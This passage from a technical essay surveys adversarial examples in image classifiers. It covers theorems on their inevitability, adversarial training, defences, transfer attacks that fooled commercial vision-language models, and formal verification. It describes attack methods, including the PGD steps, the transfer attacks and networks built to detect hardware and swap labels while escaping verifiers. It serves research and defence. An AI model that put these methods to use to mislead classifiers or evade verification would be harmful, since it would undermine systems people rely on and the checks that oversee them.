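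Sutton's result and Ford's describe the same geometry, though they may seem to conflict. With a flat boundary, 1% of noisy copies fail when the noise is √n/2.33 times as long as the smallest harmful change. This ratio is 24 for CIFAR-10 and 167 for ImageNet pictures. With much weaker noise, a tester will find almost no failures, however many samples they take.

### Theorems about every classifier

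Evidence suggests that errors lie close to most ordinary images, at least for the networks trained so far. Showing that no classifier could do better would require a theorem that covers all classifiers.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended the sphere result to any space that has the concentration property. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) restates the theorem. Let h(α, ε) be the smallest share of images that can lie within ε of a set containing at least a share α of them. If a classifier is wrong on a share α of images, then at least a share h(α, ε) lie within ε of an error. This follows directly from the definition of h, so it holds for every classifier and every source of images. Finding h is difficult. Mathematicians know it for spheres, cubes and some other simple spaces, where it rises quickly towards 1 as ε grows, but nobody has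 a formula for photographs.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a theorem that applies even to a classifier with no errors on real images, because it concerns any change of label. It treats images as points in a cube, with each of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and makes two assumptions:

- The classifier gives the label in question to no more than half of the cube.
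- The images of that class have a maximum density U. If they are spread evenly over the whole cube, U = 1, and if they are packed evenly into a thousandth of it, U = 1,000.

A random image from the class is then either mislabelled already or within a Euclidean distance ε of an image with another label, with a probability of at least

1 − U × exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.)

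The proof starts with the other labels, which cover at least half of the cube. By concentration of measure, expanding that region by ε in every direction leaves at most a fraction exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube uncovered. An image is safe only if it lies in the uncovered part, which can contain at most U times that fraction of the class's images.

If U = 1 and ε = 2, all but about one in 3.6 million images are vulnerable. A change of length 2 in a picture with 150,528 pixel values amounts to about 0.005 per value, little more than one step in an 8-bit image. The result is much weaker under the maximum norm. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, the formula gives a negative value even if U = 1, so it guarantees nothing.

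Shafahi and colleagues mention a way around the theorem. A classifier that can output "don't know" may leave most of the cube unlabelled. An attacker could still alter pictures so that the classifier outputs "don't know", but in many uses that would do less harm than a confident wrong label.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) did not assume that images spread through a cube. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe it, their theorem covers images that a smooth generator makes from lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The space of these lists is itself concentrated, so most lists are close to one whose image gets a different label. Because the generator is smooth, the two images are also close, though how close depends on how sharply the generator's output can change. However, a smooth generator that can produce both cats and dogs will also produce pictures halfway between them,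 so some of these label changes may be correct.

### Photographs fill very little of the space

Shafahi's theorem depends heavily on U. Suppose a class used only half the available range for each pixel value and was otherwise spread evenly. It would fill 1/2ⁿ of the cube, so U would be 2ⁿ, which has more than 45,000 digits for n = 150,528. The theorem would then give no guarantee for ε below about 182. Two images of random noise are typically only 158 apart, so a change of 182 could replace the picture altogether.

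Real pictures are far more restricted than this, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much space real classes take up. They enlarged three image collections by flipping, cropping and otherwise varying the pictures until each class had at least 30,000. They fitted the smallest box around each class, with its sides along the directions in which the pictures varied most. For pictures of vegetable seeds 32 pixels wide, the average box had the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.45. At 96 pixels wide, the equivalent side was 0.05.

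When they put these volumes into Shafahi's formula, it gave a negative number for any realistic attack. Even for the 32-pixel seeds, the formula would give a guarantee only once the typical change to a pixel value reached about half its full range. The team acknowledges that the varied copies are a rough substitute for all the pictures a class could contain, but the formula falls so far short of a guarantee for realistic attacks that correcting a moderate error in the volumes would not produce one.

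Direct measurements of concentration lead to a similar conclusion. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contained 1% of the images but was at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows errors to be about five times further away than this network's errors were.

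Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a more general method and applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. They searched for a region that contains a given share of the images but has as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget. In most settings, the best robustly trained networks failed far more often than concentration requires. They concluded that concentration cannot be the only cause of those failures. But they did not show that anyone could train a classifier to make errors only in such a region.

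In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) worked out what the images must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They first proved that if a classifier withstands every change of length up to ε on all but a share δ of n-dimensional images, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its images in a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−nε). Even simple shapes can have volumes that shrink exponentially as n grows. A cube with sides of 0.9, for example, has a volume of 0.9ⁿ.

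A small volume is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues also required the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has its own set, which holds all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of another class's set. Then there is a classifier that fails on at most a share δ + γ of images, even under attack. This classifier gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set. An attacker who can move an image by only ε cannot move it out of this zone, and the zones do not overlap where the sets are more than 2ε apart.

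This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume that images are spread out. Pal and colleagues give an example on the sphere in which one class is concentrated around a single point. U is then infinite, Shafahi's bound is vacuous, and separating the classes with a hyperplane gives a robust classifier.

It is still uncertain whether photographs meet the separation condition. The box measurements suggest that photographs occupy small volumes, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the separation between real classes generally impossible to check. Even if a robust classifier exists, Pal's theorem does not provide a way to train it.

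### Bounds that cover people too

Human vision is the best evidence that a robust classifier of photographs can exist. People are not perfect, but as Pal and colleagues point out, they cope very well with small changes to natural pictures. Anyone who uses a theorem to rule out all robust classifiers of photographs would have to explain how people manage this.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a bound that applies to every image classifier, and they accept that this includes people. They make no assumption about which images occur, and count every possible image equally. For any classifier of 224 × 224 colour images, and any label it gives to no more than half of all possible images, their formula implies that more than 97% of the images with that label would lose it if someone changed the right 584 of each image's 150,528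 values.

To apply this to people, Dai and Gifford imagine someone in a room who labels images on a screen or leaves them unlabelled. A computer stores the answers so that the same image always gets the same answer. Most possible images look like static and get no label, so the labelled images make up less than half of the total. The bound therefore applies to the labelled images, and a small change can turn most of them into images the person would leave unlabelled.

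Of all possible images with any recognisable content, most are only just recognisable, and a small change is enough to make them unrecognisable. People can still be robust on photographs, because nearly all of these images are nothing like photographs.

The changes in the theorem can also be visible. Dai and Gifford give the example of a parachute drawn in thin lines over a photograph. The drawing alters few pixel values, but anyone can see it, and a classifier that ignored it would arguably be wrong. The bound therefore shows that small changes can alter a label, but not that they cause mistakes, and it gives an army no reason to trust a human lookout more than a machine.

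### Do more pixels make the problem worse?

If high dimension itself caused error regions, larger images should be easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This increased the number of dimensions without changing the content.

They proved that enlarging the digits does not change how robust a classifier can be. If every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to changes of length ε, then every classifier of digits twice as wide is vulnerable to changes of length 2ε, and the reverse also holds. Doubling the width also doubles the Euclidean length of each image, so the changes stay the same size relative to the image.

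After ordinary training, however, networks for the larger digits were much easier to fool. When the team trained them on adversarially altered images instead, the change needed to fool them doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts. The extra weakness therefore came from the training rather than the number of pixels.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared two collections of images with nearly the same dimension. Digits enlarged to 56 pixels on a side have 3,136 values, and CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without training on attacked pictures. They attribute at least part of this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures, which are less tightly packed than digits. They concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the images, the attacker and the measure of distance.

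In June 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reported a more realistic test. They shrank large pictures instead of enlarging small ones, so the larger versions contained real extra detail. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to the program that made them. They trained 192 networks across four picture sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels on a side, many with some defence against attack.

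For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to make it mislabel 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. This change fell about sixfold from the smallest size to the largest for food pictures, and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated pictures.

Classifiers were therefore easier to fool on larger pictures with a change of a given strength per pixel. The total change did not shrink, however, because the largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest. Calculated from the team's figures, the Euclidean length of the change for food pictures rose from about 2.0 to about 5.2, so the errors moved further away in total distance. The falling strength per pixel still matters to a defender who cares about how visible a change is.

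These experiments measured particular networks rather than the best possible classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the images or the design of the networks is responsible. Some theorems suggest that the networks are responsible. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, a 2025 paper, is about convolutional networks with random weights and cites earlier proofs for trained two-layer networks. Such results could explain why adversarial examples are so common without implying that every possible classifier has them.

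JASON's premise therefore holds for the classifiers people have trained. They make mistakes, and for ordinary networks those mistakes lie close to most pictures. Nobody has proved the stronger claim, that no classifier could avoid this, for photographs. The closest theorems either assume that images are far more spread out than real ones, or count changes that people would notice and images that no camera would record. Nobody has disproved the claim either, because we don't know how far apart real classes are. Salvatore and colleagues found that robust networks give each label a narrower set of images, which at least suggests that training can help.

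## How far has training shrunk the error regions?

An ordinary network has almost no resistance to attack. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues studied had a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0%, because for every picture it classified correctly, the attacks found a change of at most 8/255 per pixel value that made it misclassify the picture. The most robust networks on the main public leaderboard now score about 75% on the same test. The improvement comes mainly from adversarial training, in which developers attack a network as it learns and train it on the altered pictures.

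### Training on the worst case

In ordinary training, a computer calculates a loss for each picture, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the correct label. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Adversarial training adds a search before each adjustment. A typical recipe appears in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024):

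1. Take a training picture x with label y, and add a small random change δ within the budget.
2. For each pixel value, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it 2/255 in that direction.
3. If any pixel value is now more than 8/255 from the original, bring it back to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten moves.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered picture, keeping the label y.

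The search in steps 1 to 4 is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. With a single move, it is essentially the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda. The whole procedure aims to solve

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where f_θ is the network with parameters θ, L is the loss, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, and E is the average over pictures and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's.

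The search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting", in which robust accuracy on test pictures peaks and then falls as training continues. Leading teams now add synthetic pictures from image generators to the training set. Bartoldson's best network was trained on 500 million samples, with seven synthetic pictures for every real one.

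The protection is narrow because the formula penalises errors only within the budget around training pictures and doesn't constrain what the network does elsewhere. An attacker who completely repaints a dozen pixels far exceeds the 8/255 limit, even if the rest of the picture is untouched. Stickers on real objects, which a later section covers, break the limit in the same way. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten adversarially trained networks under several norms and found failures that a test with a single norm would have missed.

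Robust accuracy falls sharply as the allowed perturbation grows. For a small CIFAR-10 network trained with ten-step PGD, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports robust accuracy of 47% at 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing.

### Why many other defences failed

Many other defences leave the classifier alone and clean up the picture before it arrives. Several looked strong until attackers adapted to them.

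The problem was usually how people tested the defences. Most attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel value. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. A tiny change now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The errors are still there, but the defence seems to work because the attack can't find them. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. An attacker can get around it by ignoring the rounding when choosing a direction, or by designing the change on an undefended network and relying on it to transfer to the defended one.

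A recent benchmark shows how much a defence's apparent success can depend on the weakness of the attack. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (February 2026) altered 1,000 pictures to fool an undefended ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They then gave the pictures to defended systems and counted the wrong labels.

| Defence | Mislabelled after a basic many-step attack | Mislabelled after a stronger attack |
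|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| Diffusion purification | 8.7% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 49.7% |

Adversarial training looks like the worst of the three defences against the basic attack, but its result changes least when the attack improves. The attack probably did not cause all the errors in the defence's 39.7%, since that figure includes pictures the network would have mislabelled anyway. Neither attack was designed to beat a particular defence, so an attacker who knew which defence was in use might do even better.

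Diffusion purification uses an image generator that has learned to remove noise step by step. The defence adds random noise to mask the attacker's pattern, and the generator then restores a clean picture for the classifier. Too little noise leaves the pattern in place, while too much destroys details that the classifier needs. The method is hard to test because the restoration takes many steps and gives a slightly different picture each time, so the gradient through the whole system takes a lot of computation and is unreliable. A weak test can easily overstate the protection.

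Researchers needed a common test that did not depend on how hard each team tried to break its own defence. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to tune. Two are refined versions of PGD. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) describes one of the others as working from the decision boundary and the other as using no gradients, which helps to expose defences that merely hide gradients. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by this score.

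The score is still only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures for which no harmful change exists within the budget. AutoAttack runs four particular searches, and a harmful change may exist that none of them finds, so a better attack could lower the score. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step PGD attack on its own gives scores about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does. Only a proof, the subject of the next section, can give a figure that no future attack will reduce.

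### The leaderboard, and what robustness costs

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network in each of the leaderboard's four categories. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10.

| Pictures | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary network |
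|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

These are the best results on the leaderboard, but its newest network dates from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere. The two robust accuracies are not directly comparable because the ImageNet budget is half the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

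On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, the most robust network mislabels 6.4% of unaltered pictures, nearly 13 times as many as the best ordinary network. For a user who faces no attacks, such as the maker of a photo app, adversarial training could easily do more harm than good. An army has to weigh the extra mistakes on unaltered pictures against the attacks that the training would stop.

Part of this gap exists because the best ordinary networks have better designs, and some of them trained on far more data. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet networks with ordinary ones of the same design, the average loss of clean accuracy was 8.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, the average was 7.9 points for the 41 networks with an exact match. The smallest loss in that category against the best ordinary network was 4.3 points, for a hybrid that combines a robust classifier with an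 ordinary one.

### Would more computing power solve it?

To find out how far the same methods could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on sets of up to 100 million synthetic pictures. They fitted the results to a formula for the loss under attack. If the synthetic pictures were perfect, the formula would be

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

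where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The fitted value of E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10.

Even getting close to that ceiling would be impractical. The team estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is several hundred million times the computation used for their best network, which had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The estimate extrapolates far from one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could make it obsolete.

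The predicted ceiling may reflect the test as much as the networks. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. If people would label all the other altered pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer showed their original subject clearly. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like a different object, and most of the people who looked at them agreed with the network's "wrong" label.

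A robust network resists faint noise, so an attack sometimes has to add something to the picture that people can see too. The standard test still counts the original label as correct, so it treats some reasonable answers as errors. Excluding the 727 pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The gap between them is 17 percentage points, about the same as before.

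The comparison favours people in that the attacks targeted the network, and nobody searched for the changes that would best mislead each person. The 90% figure for human accuracy is also very rough, because it comes from only three raters, all members of the research team.

### Robust networks and human categories

Adversarial training could still have a wider benefit if it led networks to sort pictures the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this with four robust ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026). They adjusted the inputs of an image generator until two of the networks gave the same picture different labels, such as "lion" and "race car", usually with high confidence. They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

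The four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The networks' scores had to average about 50%, because the two networks in each pair disagreed and each human answer could match only one of them, but individual scores could have been much further apart. In simulations, a network that shared people's categories scored about 86%. None of the four scored close to that, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

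A fairer comparison involved 17 other robust networks, which had not been used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

These results do not mean that adversarial training failed at its own task. The training constrains a classifier only on small alterations of photographs, and the generated pictures were not of that kind. A classifier in use will also receive pictures that the training does not cover, and higher robust accuracy does not seem to make its judgements of them more like a human's.

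### Have large vision-language models outgrown the problem?

The networks on RobustBench are small by current standards and choose from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary text, are much larger and learn from far more data. They typically pass a picture through an image encoder, a network that turns it into lists of numbers for a language model to use. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that many of these models use encoders such as CLIP and may inherit the encoders' weaknesses.

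Attackers cannot compute gradients for a commercial model whose parameters are secret. Instead, they alter a picture until several public encoders represent it much like a different picture, and hope that it fools the commercial model too. This still works on recent models. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

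Newer models are not always harder to fool. An attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded in 69.2% of attempts against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7.

Success rates depend heavily on what counts as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes a strict count that requires a similarity score of at least 0.9 between the model's answer and the attacker's target. By that standard, its best attack succeeded only 3% to 12% of the time against standard GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The rates for "thinking" versions were 3% to 15%, so extended reasoning gave no clear protection. A description can be wrong without matching the attacker's target, so these low rates do not show that the models usually described the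 pictures correctly.

Results for one model may not apply to another. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which also found failures in image moderation, cautions that its rates do not mean every model or application is equally vulnerable.

Adversarial training can help here too, but it again reduces clean accuracy. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) retrained an image encoder on attacked pictures. Compared with earlier methods that trained on category labels, this raised average robust accuracy by about 12% at a budget of 2/255 and 6.5% at 4/255. These budgets are a quarter and a half of the usual one for CIFAR-10. The loss of clean accuracy was smaller than with the earlier methods.

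Vision-language models also make mistakes on unaltered pictures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 problems that require careful looking, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Developers have released stronger models since that test in July. In November, the best of eight models in *HumanSightBench* (2026) solved 65.6% of 2,876 visual questions within three tries, although its makers had checked that people could solve all of them.

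On easier questions, the best models are nearly always right on a single try, but less reliable over repeated tries. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 simple tasks, some with text alone and some with pictures. One was to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

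Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so its error rates are probably higher than those on everyday pictures. The drop from one try to several still matters to anyone testing such a model for a critical use, because a model that answers correctly once may get the same picture wrong on another try.

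## What can be proved about a trained classifier?

Formal verification tries to prove that no change within the perturbation budget can make the classifier wrong. Failed attacks cannot prove this, however many there are. Such proofs are relevant to JASON's third premise, that nobody can know a network's response to all possible inputs, because a single proof can cover more images than anyone could test.

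### The usual property

Most verification work concerns local robustness. Take an image x whose correct label is y. A network is locally robust at x if y has the highest score for every image x′ within ε of x. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, express this through margins, the amounts by which the correct label's score exceeds the others:

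min over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and over all i ≠ y, of [f_y(x′) − f_i(x′)] > 0,

where f_i(x′) is the network's score for label i.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove this statement. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which it finds a proof. If the verifier is sound, a network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack, which is an upper bound.

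Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, which are active when their input is positive. Once we fix which units are active, the network is a single linear function and its minimum is easy to find. But with 300 units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10⁹⁰.

A good verifier skips most of these combinations, but it cannot always do so. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of test problems that each encode a logical formula in a small ReLU network. The inputs stand for true-or-false variables, and the network can produce a certain output only if some choice of values makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such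 formula can be made true, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

### A worked example

Suppose two pixel values, x1 and x2, can each lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Two units, h1 and h2, both compute max(0, x1 − x2), and the margin is 0.1 + h1 − h2. The units cancel, so the margin is always 0.1 and the property holds. The three main verification methods differ in how close they get to this answer.

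**Interval bound propagation** calculates a lowest and a highest value for each unit, layer by layer. Here x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each unit lies between 0 and 0.2. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.1 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.1, which does not prove that the margin stays positive. The bound is negative because the calculation combines the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of its twin, and no input can produce both.

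For a full layer, the method keeps a centre μ and a radius r for each value. If the layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r. For a single weighted sum, this gives the exact worst case, the same total that Goodfellow's attacker reached by pushing every pixel in its most harmful direction. Slack appears when a later layer combines values that cannot all be at their extremes together, and it grows with depth. However, the method needs only about as much computation as running the network twice.

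**Linear relaxation** replaces each unit with straight lines above and below it. Write z for x1 − x2. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the graph of max(0, z) stays on or below the line 0.5z + 0.1, and on or above any line az with a slope a between 0 and 1. Using the lower line with a = 0.5 for h1 and the upper line for h2 gives

margin ≥ 0.1 + 0.5z − (0.5z + 0.1) = 0.

The z terms cancel because the calculation kept them as a formula instead of turning them into ranges. This improves the bound from −0.1 to 0, but the property requires a margin above 0, so the bound still narrowly fails to prove it. With a slope of a = 0 or a = 1, the bound drops back to −0.1. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically.

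**Branch and bound** divides the problem into cases. If z is at least 0, both units equal z and the margin is 0.1 + z − z = 0.1. If z is at most 0, both units equal 0 and the margin is again 0.1. These cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. The proof needs the formula as well as the split, because with plain intervals each unit in the first case would still range from 0 to 0.2, leaving the bound at −0.1.

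On a large network, a verifier starts with a bound that is quick to compute and splits only the cases that this bound does not settle. It continues until every case has a positive bound, it finds a counterexample, or it runs out of time. At worst, each further split doubles the number of cases.

### Training networks that are easy to check

Networks that adversarial training has made hard to fool can still be hard to verify. Melis and colleagues adversarially trained several seven-layer networks, one of which, for handwritten digits, withstood AutoAttack on 98.97% of test pictures. α,β-CROWN failed to verify any of the first ten test pictures within 1,000 seconds on any of the networks.

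Certified training makes a network easier to verify. During training, it uses interval bound propagation to compute a lower bound on each margin, then calculates the loss as if those bounds were the real margins. This loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas an attack gives a lower bound. Training on interval bounds alone greatly reduces clean accuracy, so recent methods combine interval bounds with attacks.

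Melis and colleagues propose AD-CERT, which starts from an adversarially trained "teacher" network. A "student" network of the same design learns to give attacked pictures the scores that the teacher gives the clean versions, and to keep its own interval bounds tight. The table compares them. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Pictures and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
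|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

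At 8/255, the student's certified accuracy is less than one percentage point below its accuracy under attack, so the verifier reaches a definite result for nearly every picture. But training the student to be verifiable lowered its clean accuracy by almost 20 points, and it now mislabels nearly half of all unaltered pictures.

The 35.84% is also far below the 75.28% robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison. Most of that gap does not come from the demand for proof, since the teacher, which has the same small design as the student, reaches only 41.99%. But making a network larger can lower its certified accuracy. At 2/255, a wider version of one CIFAR-10 network that Ladner and colleagues describe had slightly better clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy was 60.28%, down from 66.04%. The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the wider network's pictures, compared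 with 7% for the narrower one.

Tighter bounds don't help training either. Melis and colleagues review evidence that networks trained with linear relaxations end up worse than those trained with cruder interval bounds, perhaps because the tighter bounds change abruptly during training, which makes good parameters harder to find.

Progress at the larger budget has nearly stopped. Plain interval training, introduced in 2018, reaches 35.28% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when tuned well, only about half a point below AD-CERT. SortNet, a design whose outputs cannot change faster than its inputs, reaches 40.39%, but it does worse than recent methods at smaller budgets.

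Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned four methods in the same way and reached the same view of progress. They also found that many published scores are too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings based on results on the test pictures. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate pictures, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse.

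In their study, verifying the best CIFAR-10 networks from one training method at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and barely changed the comparison, so the longer searches add few proofs.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Verifier developers compete each year on a shared set of problems. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the image problems.

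| Task | Parameters in each network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, the most of any network in the competition, but size alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow a change to just one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Transformers, the design behind most current vision-language models, are much harder to verify for their size. Those in the competition have two or three layers and label only about 60% of clean pictures correctly, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their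 problems unsettled when each pixel value could change by at most 1/255.

The organisers of several tasks had removed the easiest pictures, so these shares are not certified accuracies. The traffic-sign result is still discouraging. Two of the three networks tested label more than 95% of clean German signs correctly, but no verifier proved robustness for any of the 45 problems, even at the smallest perturbation budget, one step in an 8-bit image.

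Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including one from α,β-CROWN. Some errors were harmless to safety, such as reporting a counterexample in the wrong format. A false proof is worse and harder to catch, because the right answer may be unknown. The organisers therefore include problems with hidden counterexamples, and they hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that another program can check.

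### Rounding errors

Even a flawless verifier usually proves something about an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simple example. A computer that uses a common number format and rounds down cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, so it gets 0 when it calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right, but 1 when it calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. Chips that add many numbers in parallel may change the order of the additions from one run to the next, so the same network can give slightly different scores for the same picture.

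Floating-point error can invalidate a proof when the margin is close to zero. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that a network mislabelled even though a verifier had declared it robust there.

Szász and colleagues showed that someone who designs the network can do much more damage. They built networks that detect the order or precision of a computer's arithmetic operations and behave differently on a chosen type of machine, for example by swapping the labels. All the verifiers they tested missed this. The attack requires control over the network and knowledge of the hardware, so it should worry a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier more than a developer checking for honest mistakes.

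One remedy is to verify the arithmetic that the deployed machine actually performs, but Szász and colleagues argue that this takes far more computation. Another is to make the arithmetic predictable. *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking calculations done on someone else's hardware, notes that software can force different chips to give identical results, but that this is considerably slower and takes considerable engineering work. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and so makes rounding errors easier to bound.

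### Randomised smoothing

The methods described so far have to follow a calculation through every layer. Randomised smoothing avoids this and works with a network of any size or design. It creates a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common label.

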